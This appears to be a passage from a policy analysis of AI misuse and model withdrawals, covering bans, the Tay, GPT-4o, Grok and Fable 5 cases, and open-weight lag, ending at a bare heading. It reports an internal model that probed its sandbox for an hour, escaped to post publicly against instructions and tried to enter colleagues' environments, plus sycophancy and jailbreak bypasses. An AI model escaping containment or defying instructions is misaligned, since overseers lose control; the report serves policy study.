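After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and began to build systems for detecting autonomous attacks early. By June 2026 it had extended its detectors to cover the warning signs from the study of banned accounts. Its most capable models now blocked requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft as they came in, and defenders could apply for permission to do work the safeguards might otherwise stop. By September it had added classifiers for weapons development and detection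 rules based on the habits of particular groups. It could also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

Real misuse led to changes in the safeguards, as the case for iterative deployment requires. It is much less clear whether those changes reduced misuse.

The most encouraging evidence is that only one case of misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which have the strictest safeguards. That case was illicit distillation (using a model's answers without permission to train a rival). A researcher working on bird flu in a country that Anthropic does not serve used only two older, weaker models for this work, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked it. But Fable had been public for less than three months of the period, including a suspension. Attackers may need time to move to a new model, and Anthropic may need time to find them. Every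 attack in the table above involved models that were easier to misuse, and these were capable enough to take over a company's cloud in three hours.

The obvious test of a repair is how often the same people or methods return after it. Neither Anthropic's reports nor the study of banned accounts gives a rate. There are only individual cases, and they are not reassuring. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of the bans and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that was probably Russian. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about an operation in Kenya also concerned people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier misuse.

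Attackers have also reused methods that Anthropic had already seen. In November 2025, Anthropic described the espionage group's method as a first. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, some of whom used free public tools that reproduced much of the group's system. The method spread even though Anthropic had learned from the first case. What it learned may have helped it catch later attackers sooner, but the reports don't give the detection times needed to tell.

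Companies could easily give a better measure of this by publishing the share of banned groups they find again within 30 days, and how long each group was active before and after the ban. If a group typically works for 21 days before each ban and needs three days to get back in, bans keep it out 12.5% of the time. If it needs three months, they keep it out about 81% of the time. These two situations have very different implications for iterative deployment, and the published cases do not show which is more typical.

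### What companies cannot see

Even a good measure of recurrence would miss attackers who move to another company's model. After Anthropic's bans, the developer of the biology platform changed it to send sensitive requests to more permissive models. Before each update, the developer wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. In Anthropic's records this looks like less misuse, but the research continued. Such switching may be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that some attackers use different models at different stages of their work.

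Companies can partly solve this problem by sharing information, as OpenAI did with its tip about Kenya, but only if they can see what their users do. The fully automated system that Google described in November 2026 ran partly on models the attackers hosted themselves. A ban can also come too late to affect a finished product. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs on models inside the country, so the ban stopped only further development with Claude.

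Agreements not to keep customers' data also hide some misuse. The biology platform sent its traffic through a service with such an agreement. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to want these agreements.

Nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected, but companies could estimate part of it from the tips they receive. If outsiders report 20 operations to a company and it already knew about 15, it is catching roughly three-quarters of the operations that outsiders can see. Two tips Anthropic received about influence operations show that outsiders sometimes notice misuse first, but Anthropic has not published how many other tips only confirmed what it already knew. The estimate would also leave out attackers quiet enough that nobody has noticed them.

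## What withdrawing a model has achieved

A ban removes one customer, often only until that customer opens another account. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it from everybody. If it does so as soon as it detects misuse, attackers can't reach any more victims through that model while engineers diagnose and fix the problem, even if that takes weeks. But all the legitimate users lose the model for that time too.

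### Between a ban and a shutdown

A company also has many options in between. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses into five groups, roughly in order of increasing commercial cost.

The mildest measures restrict particular users. A company can block people who have misused the model, which probably does it little commercial harm, or admit only people it has approved, which also shuts out legitimate users it hasn't checked. It can also limit how often people use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. A cap slows down an attacker's agents, but also the heaviest legitimate users, who may be the best customers.

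Restrictions on what the model can do affect more people. A company can filter answers, shorten the model's memory of a conversation or stop it from setting its own subgoals, but this makes the product worse for everyone who used those features honestly. The company can also bar the model from high-stakes work or from using outside tools, but it then loses those markets and, to enforce the rule, has to find out what its customers are doing. The last resort is a shutdown, which can mean anything from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

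O'Brien and colleagues worry most about the harm a shutdown can do. It can break the applications that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor, so a cautious company may fall behind a careless one. In some industries, suddenly losing the model could lead to deaths. They recommend that developers arrange substitutes for customers who can't do without the model, and that their contracts reserve the right to restrict it.

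They also imagined a case of agentic misuse. A company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and attackers' agents then use the model to destabilise a small country and steal computer-chip secrets. The company learns of the destabilisation campaign from journalists. It leaves the model online but restores the lower cap for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work. It lifts that cap several months later, after the attackers have been identified.

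In another of their scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to invent jailbreaks faster than the company can block them, so the company withdraws its own model completely. The two decisions differ because no narrower measure can keep up in the second case, which seems like the right test for whether to withdraw a model.

### Tay, GPT-4o and Grok

One of the earliest well-known withdrawals of a chatbot was a response to misuse, though not by agents. In March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman, on Twitter. Within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, then producing its own. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort by some users to provoke inappropriate replies.

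The decision was easy because Tay had been online for less than a day and hardly anyone depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many customers have built on.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had far more users when an update in April 2025 made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

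OpenAI made a crude fix after three days and a complete one after about five, which is close to the best response under the earlier arithmetic. It helped that OpenAI could go back to an acceptable earlier version, so users never lost access to their chatbot.

The case is also good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, although OpenAI could have learned part of this without releasing the update. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release even though some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch and to take testers' impressions more seriously.

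Elon Musk's company xAI was slower to restrict its chatbot, Grok. On December 29, 2025, Musk's social network X began letting users alter photos of real people with Grok, and many used it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced over three million sexualised images in 11 days, almost 25,000 of which showed children (Newswav, *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

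On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. But the separate Grok app still let anyone generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X took until January 14 to announce measures to stop Grok from undressing real people, Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

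Grok produced three million images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. At that average rate, switching the feature off after two days would have prevented about 2.5 million of them. The company took a long time to act, and the time needed to detect the problem and find its cause can't explain much of the delay, since Grok posted the images in public and everyone could see which feature was responsible. The company never withdrew Grok itself.

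The consequences also continued after the restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case against X's owner on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in mid-October.

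### How Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the first time a government had forced a leading AI company to withdraw a model. Anthropic had released them on June 9, Fable to the public and Mythos to a few trusted partners. It had told the US government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

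Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, and then over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls.

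That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did, but also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Axios reports that by Friday morning at least five other companies had also called officials.

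Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using either model without government approval. Restricting certain users is one of the milder responses on O'Brien and colleagues' list. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

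*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a post in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's reasons. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused because he didn't think the bypass was serious. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. He added that the administration had acted reluctantly and not because of its earlier disputes with Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

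Concern about Chinese access may have been another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter, who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear how the group might have got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not raised the subject in their conversations about the bypass and the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a stronger claim, that the group had already used Amazon's technique on Fable. That claim needs better support, since Albergotti mentions only access to Mythos.

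### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic objected the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that testers who spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards had found no universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

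Anthropic later compared Fable with weaker models. Amazon had reported that Fable identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Anthropic also asked eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5, to write the demonstration, and all succeeded.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed, in effect, about what attackers would lose if the model went offline. Suppose attackers using the bypass would reach ten victims a day and a repair takes 18 days. Withdrawing the model during the repair spares 180 victims if no other model can do the work, but only 18 if nine in ten attackers can switch to another model. According to Anthropic's tests, nearly all of them could have switched, so the shutdown would have protected almost nobody from this technique. Sacks's argument works only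 if the bypass gave people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic stood to gain from its own conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a review of Amazon's report that Anthropic requested from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. Moussouris found that the researchers had made the sort of request that defenders need to make, and she considered answering such requests the most valuable thing a model can do for security. By this account, the technique did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous skill, which is combining several flaws into a complete attack. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Fable was not uniquely good at finding or exploiting flaws, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

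The government's best defence is that officials couldn't know on Friday how far the bypass went. Someone who gets slightly past a safeguard may soon get further, and the model behind this safeguard was unusually good at hacking. A shutdown of a day or two while experts checked would therefore have been reasonable. But Anthropic had already compared Fable with other public models by Friday evening, and even if the government wanted to repeat that work, that hardly explains why Fable stayed offline for 19 days.

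The government also didn't apply the same standard to everyone. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. That is a sensible reason to watch Mythos more closely, but it doesn't explain why officials should worry about Fable doing something the other models could also do.

### What the shutdown changed

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with the retrained classifier, which almost always blocked Amazon's technique. If Sacks was right that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass, the order probably got it fixed. But Anthropic could have trained the same classifier while the model was online, so the shutdown mainly put pressure on the company and added little to what its engineers could learn.

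Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The prediction about the fix was too pessimistic, at least for the exact technique in the report, but the one about defenders was about right, given the extra false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

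Anthropic also changed how it handles reports of jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying a preliminary fix for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed how severe they were. It also offered government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. These changes could help Anthropic correct problems faster in a real emergency, and it might not have made them so soon without the dispute. But the dispute they came from was about misuse, and nobody has shown that any attacker used the bypass.

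The order may also have made people less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. After it reported a narrow bypass to Anthropic and then to officials, Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks, so the next investor who finds something similar may well tell only the developer.

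*AI Debris*, a 2026 paper on what remains after an AI system fails, suggests a remedy from aviation, where it says incident reporting works only because the law protects those who report from some of the legal consequences. Without similar protection, the organisations with the least to hide would be the ones to adopt a formal withdrawal procedure. Anthropic did invite more reports after the shutdown by opening a new programme for researchers who find jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model doesn't inevitably discourage reporting.

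Critics also objected to how the government had acted. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order rested on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* called the order improvised and inconsistent with the administration's own position. A week earlier, the administration had insisted that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which US national security depends, and then it made Anthropic do that to allied governments. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it became unavailable.

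*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It recommends that developers, their customers and regulators each prepare a standard procedure and practise it. Anthropic might have learned from a rehearsal, before it was given 90 minutes to act, that it could not separate its users by nationality.

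### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

OpenAI withdrew a model in 2026 under much easier conditions, when only some of its employees could use it. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI paused access after the employees noticed that the model worked around restrictions.

In one case, OpenAI had the model compete on a public benchmark where contestants try to train a small language model in the fewest steps. The model found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, found one, and posted its method publicly. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

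OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six record-setting entries later cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which read the post while another company was testing it on the same benchmark. The public got a slightly better way to train small models, which did no harm. Withdrawing the model that wrote the post could not have taken the method back, nor could it have taken back a working exploit if the model had posted one.

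During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved better in real use. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user reviews it. OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

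That test slightly favored the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them after studying these same failures. "Low severity" is also a broader category than it sounds. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. A security team would have called that an attempted break-in if a stranger had done it.

Still, this is the clearest example of the feedback loop working as defenders of iterative deployment describe. After restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account in July. But its users were cooperative, it controlled the setting, and no customer suffered from the pause.

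### Comparing the cases

The times to withdrawal below run from release, because the first misuse often has no known date.

| Case | Trigger | Who noticed | Time to withdrawal | Time to return | Main lesson | Harm left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users provoked offensive posts | Twitter users and Microsoft | 16 hours | No lasting return | Users will coordinate to provoke a chatbot | Offensive posts |
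| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Sycophantic answers | OpenAI and its users | 3 days to a crude fix, about 5 to full rollback | Old version replaced it at once | Test for sycophancy before release | Unknown effects on users |
| Grok image editing, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | The public | 11 days to a first limit, 16 to a broader one | Never fully withdrawn | Block the editing itself, since a paywall was not enough | Millions of images |
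| Fable 5, 2026 | Reported bypass | Amazon | 3 days | 19 days | Handle reports faster and agree on how to rate them | No known attack |
| OpenAI's internal model, 2026 | Model evaded restrictions | OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Monitor whole sequences of actions | Others copied one result |

A hosted model can go offline quickly once somebody decides to withdraw it. Fable was offline within five hours of the formal order and nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. In the PaperCut campaign, a shutdown nine hours after the attacker's first download would have been too late to protect the first victim but early enough to prevent the mass attack. Fable's shutdown came roughly a day after Jassy's first conversation with the White House, and with a delay that long, a shutdown in the PaperCut campaign would have come during the mass attack.

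Before withdrawing a model, the developer would have to notice the misuse. Tay and Grok did their harm in public, but people who misuse agents usually hide what they are doing. The short times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how soon a company would withdraw a model used for a hidden attack. They also come only from cases in which somebody acted. If a company discussed a withdrawal and decided against it, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

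### Withdrawal because of attackers' agents

There seems to be no public case of a company or government withdrawing a model because attackers' agents were using it. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of September 2025, it banned accounts and improved its classifiers but kept Claude on sale. It responded in much the same way to the attacks it described a year later. Tay and Grok were misused, but by people asking a chatbot for offensive words or pictures. Fable went offline because of a bypass that researchers had reported. The closest thing to an exception is the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos. That suspicion rests on a single anonymous source and doesn't include any account of what the group did with the model, if it had access at all.

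Companies have at least said they might withdraw a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to restore an earlier version or discontinue a model "if significant misuse risks emerge during production", with removal from the market as a last resort. The evaluation criticises the developer for not making clear exactly what would trigger these steps. A promise is also much weaker evidence than an actual withdrawal, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) distinguishes the two in its classification of responses to real incidents. Besides full withdrawals, its examples include halting a model in one country, pausing a rollout and limiting what a model can do in certain settings.

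One explanation for the missing case is that banning attackers is usually better than withdrawing the model. Suppose attackers using one model reach ten victims a day, and bans stop eight in ten of their attacks, leaving two victims a day. If half of the remaining attackers would switch to another model after a withdrawal, withdrawing it would spare only one more victim a day. A company with millions of users could reasonably decide against that, especially if some of them use the model to defend hospitals.

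But if banned attackers come back within days, as the operator of the biology platform did, bans may stop only two attacks in ten. A withdrawal would then spare four more victims a day on the same assumptions, and more than that if no other model is as good. O'Brien and colleagues' imagined company shut its model down in this situation, but a real company would find it hardest to do so then, because the model that attackers could least easily replace would be its best one and probably the one that earned it the most money.

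The absence of a case could mean that companies are being proportionate or that they are merely reluctant. Fable doesn't help much either, because Anthropic's September report linked almost no misuse to Fable or Mythos, so there were few known attackers for the June shutdown to stop. These withdrawals are good evidence that developers can remove a hosted model and sometimes improve it before it returns, but very weak evidence that a developer would pull a profitable model while agents were using it to attack people, or that doing so would stop the attackers.

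## What withdrawal cannot undo

When a developer withdraws a model, nobody can send it new requests. But intruders still have the data they stole and often a way back into the network, and people who learned a method of attack from the model still know it. Other companies' models may also be able to do the same work by then, in which case the attacks can continue.

### Stolen data and leftover access

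In one operation Anthropic described in September 2026, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The data included millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers, and the thieves posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. Banks can replace the cards fairly quickly, but governments rarely change a person's identity number, so some of the victims may be at risk of fraud for decades. The Russian-speaking group whose agents rebuilt its malware also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design and suppliers, and nobody can make that design secret again.

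An AI company usually cannot remove an intruder's access to a victim's systems, though somebody else can. The same group used AI to register its own devices in victims' cloud systems, as if they belonged to the organisation. It also linked itself to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an extra device and turned off read receipts so that the victims would not notice it copying their conversations. Those devices stay connected after a ban until the victim finds and removes them. In the earlier arithmetic, the harm from this continued access is part of U, the damage that continues after the fix. A faster withdrawal reduces U only by preventing break-ins that have not happened yet.

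### Exploits and attack tools

A finished exploit works without the model that wrote it, but it becomes less valuable as people install the patch.

Attack frameworks, the software that attackers build around a model, remain useful after that model is withdrawn. Some, such as PentAGI, are free to download. No patch makes them obsolete, and attackers can connect them to a better model whenever one comes out, so a framework may become more dangerous over time. Defenders can use the same frameworks to test their own networks, and they can switch models too.

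### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented computers without contacting its maker, so the maker has no account to ban. A new classifier doesn't help either, because an attacker can leave it out.

Trained refusals are part of a model's parameters, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals by training the model further or by suppressing the internal pattern that produces them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore warns, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves, however well it resists jailbreaks.

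Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. It refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it develop exploits as an agent without stating a malicious purpose. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model's successor, GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest that the safeguards on Z.ai's models are easy to get around.

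Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in this work, and Z.ai then released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. If somebody finds a serious problem after release, Z.ai can fix the next version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Developers of open models can learn as much from a release as other developers, perhaps more, but they can apply what they learn only to models they haven't released yet.

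Companies that host open models can still monitor and ban their customers. This stops an attacker only if every host does it and the attacker can't afford to rent the hardware directly.

### How far open models are behind

Most estimates of the lag are based on when a closed model first reached an open model's score on some set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When its weights came out on November 4, 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

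Other estimates of the overall lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability in two ways in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though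 AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. The gap of four to seven months was down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Two later measurements suggest that the hacking lag has stayed about the same. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, five months before Kimi's weights did.

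| Estimate (2026) | Open model | Overall lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Average since January | 4 months | – |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | – |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | – | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 | – |
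| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 5 months |

The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and this seems to help open models more. The scores are also imprecise. The open models in Edwards and Emberson's analysis were 8 points behind on average, but the confidence interval for a single model, Kimi K2.6, is about 11 points wide.

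Even when open models lag by only a few months, the difference in ability can be large if the best closed model has just improved a lot. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, only 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. But Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

Averages are least informative about the hardest tasks. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never built an exploit that could run any code the attacker wanted, while the leading models built one for 20 of the flaws on average.

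### Training one model on another's answers

A developer can catch up through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and training a "student" model to produce similar answers. The teacher's reasoning is particularly useful to include in the training, because the student can then learn how to reach an answer. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without the consent of the teacher's owner.

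The largest case in Anthropic's September report involved operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day, with a reported peak of nearly 3 million. The operators added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved to another group.

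The count and the attribution both come from Anthropic, and the count doesn't show how many exchanges ended up in training data. Anthropic wrote that the transcripts helped train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. But in Edwards and Emberson's data, versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 came out between February and April, so exchanges from May to July can't have helped train those versions. Either the campaign started before the period Anthropic counted, or the transcripts went into later versions.

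Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, makes even a hosted release harder to reverse. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, Alibaba would still have its transcripts of exchanges with Claude and any model it had trained on them. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's classifiers. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

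Safeguards can make it harder to copy a model's skills into another model. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards got in the way. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Z.ai employees considered weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore didn't stop Z.ai from getting the skills from other models, much as a banned attacker can move to another company's model.

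People disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. In April 2026 a White House memo claimed that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) gives a counterexample from a security researcher, in which GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat it on a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws. This is only one test, but if the allegation is true, GLM-5.1 must have learned some of its skill elsewhere, which suggests that protecting the original model would only slow such a developer down.

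### When attackers can switch models

If a share s of attackers switch to another model after a withdrawal, and each does r times as much harm with it as before, the withdrawal prevents a share 1 − sr of the harm. The earlier calculation for the Fable shutdown assumed that attackers who switched would do just as much harm with the substitute (r = 1).

The July tests of Kimi K3 give some idea of r for an attacker who can no longer use the leading closed models. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The table assumes that nine in ten attackers switch and that harm is proportional to success in the test, which is a big simplification.

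| What the attacker needs | r | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| To run a known exploit against unpatched systems | 1 (assumed) | 10% |
| To get partway through a network | 0.6 | 46% |
| To take over the whole network in one attempt | 0.15 | 86% |
| To build a full exploit for V8 | 0 | 100% |

Withdrawing the leading models would have prevented most of the harm from the most difficult attacks but little of the harm from simple mass attacks. The PaperCut campaign was closer to a simple mass attack, and its agents already ran on a DeepSeek model.

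Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time, which is about the best models' success rate on a single attempt. Repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on its network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a well-monitored company might stop an attacker after one failed attempt.

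Withdrawing only one closed model usually does less than withdrawing them all, because its closed rivals are better substitutes than any open model. On CAISI's exploit-building test in July, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If only Anthropic had withdrawn its model, attackers could have switched to GPT-5.5, which scored slightly higher. If OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-5.5, they would have had to use GLM-5.2, which scored about half as high. However, CAISI had turned off the closed models' extra safeguards, which a real attacker would have to get past.

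A withdrawal also prevents less harm the later it comes. Suppose a new model lets attackers reach ten more victims a day than any other model would, and an open model catches up after 150 days. Permanently withdrawing the new model on day 3 prevents 1,470 of those victims. Withdrawing it on day 120 prevents 300, and withdrawing it after day 150 prevents none. The government suspended Fable 5 on day 3, but over a bypass that gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models.

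### What the spread means for releasing in steps

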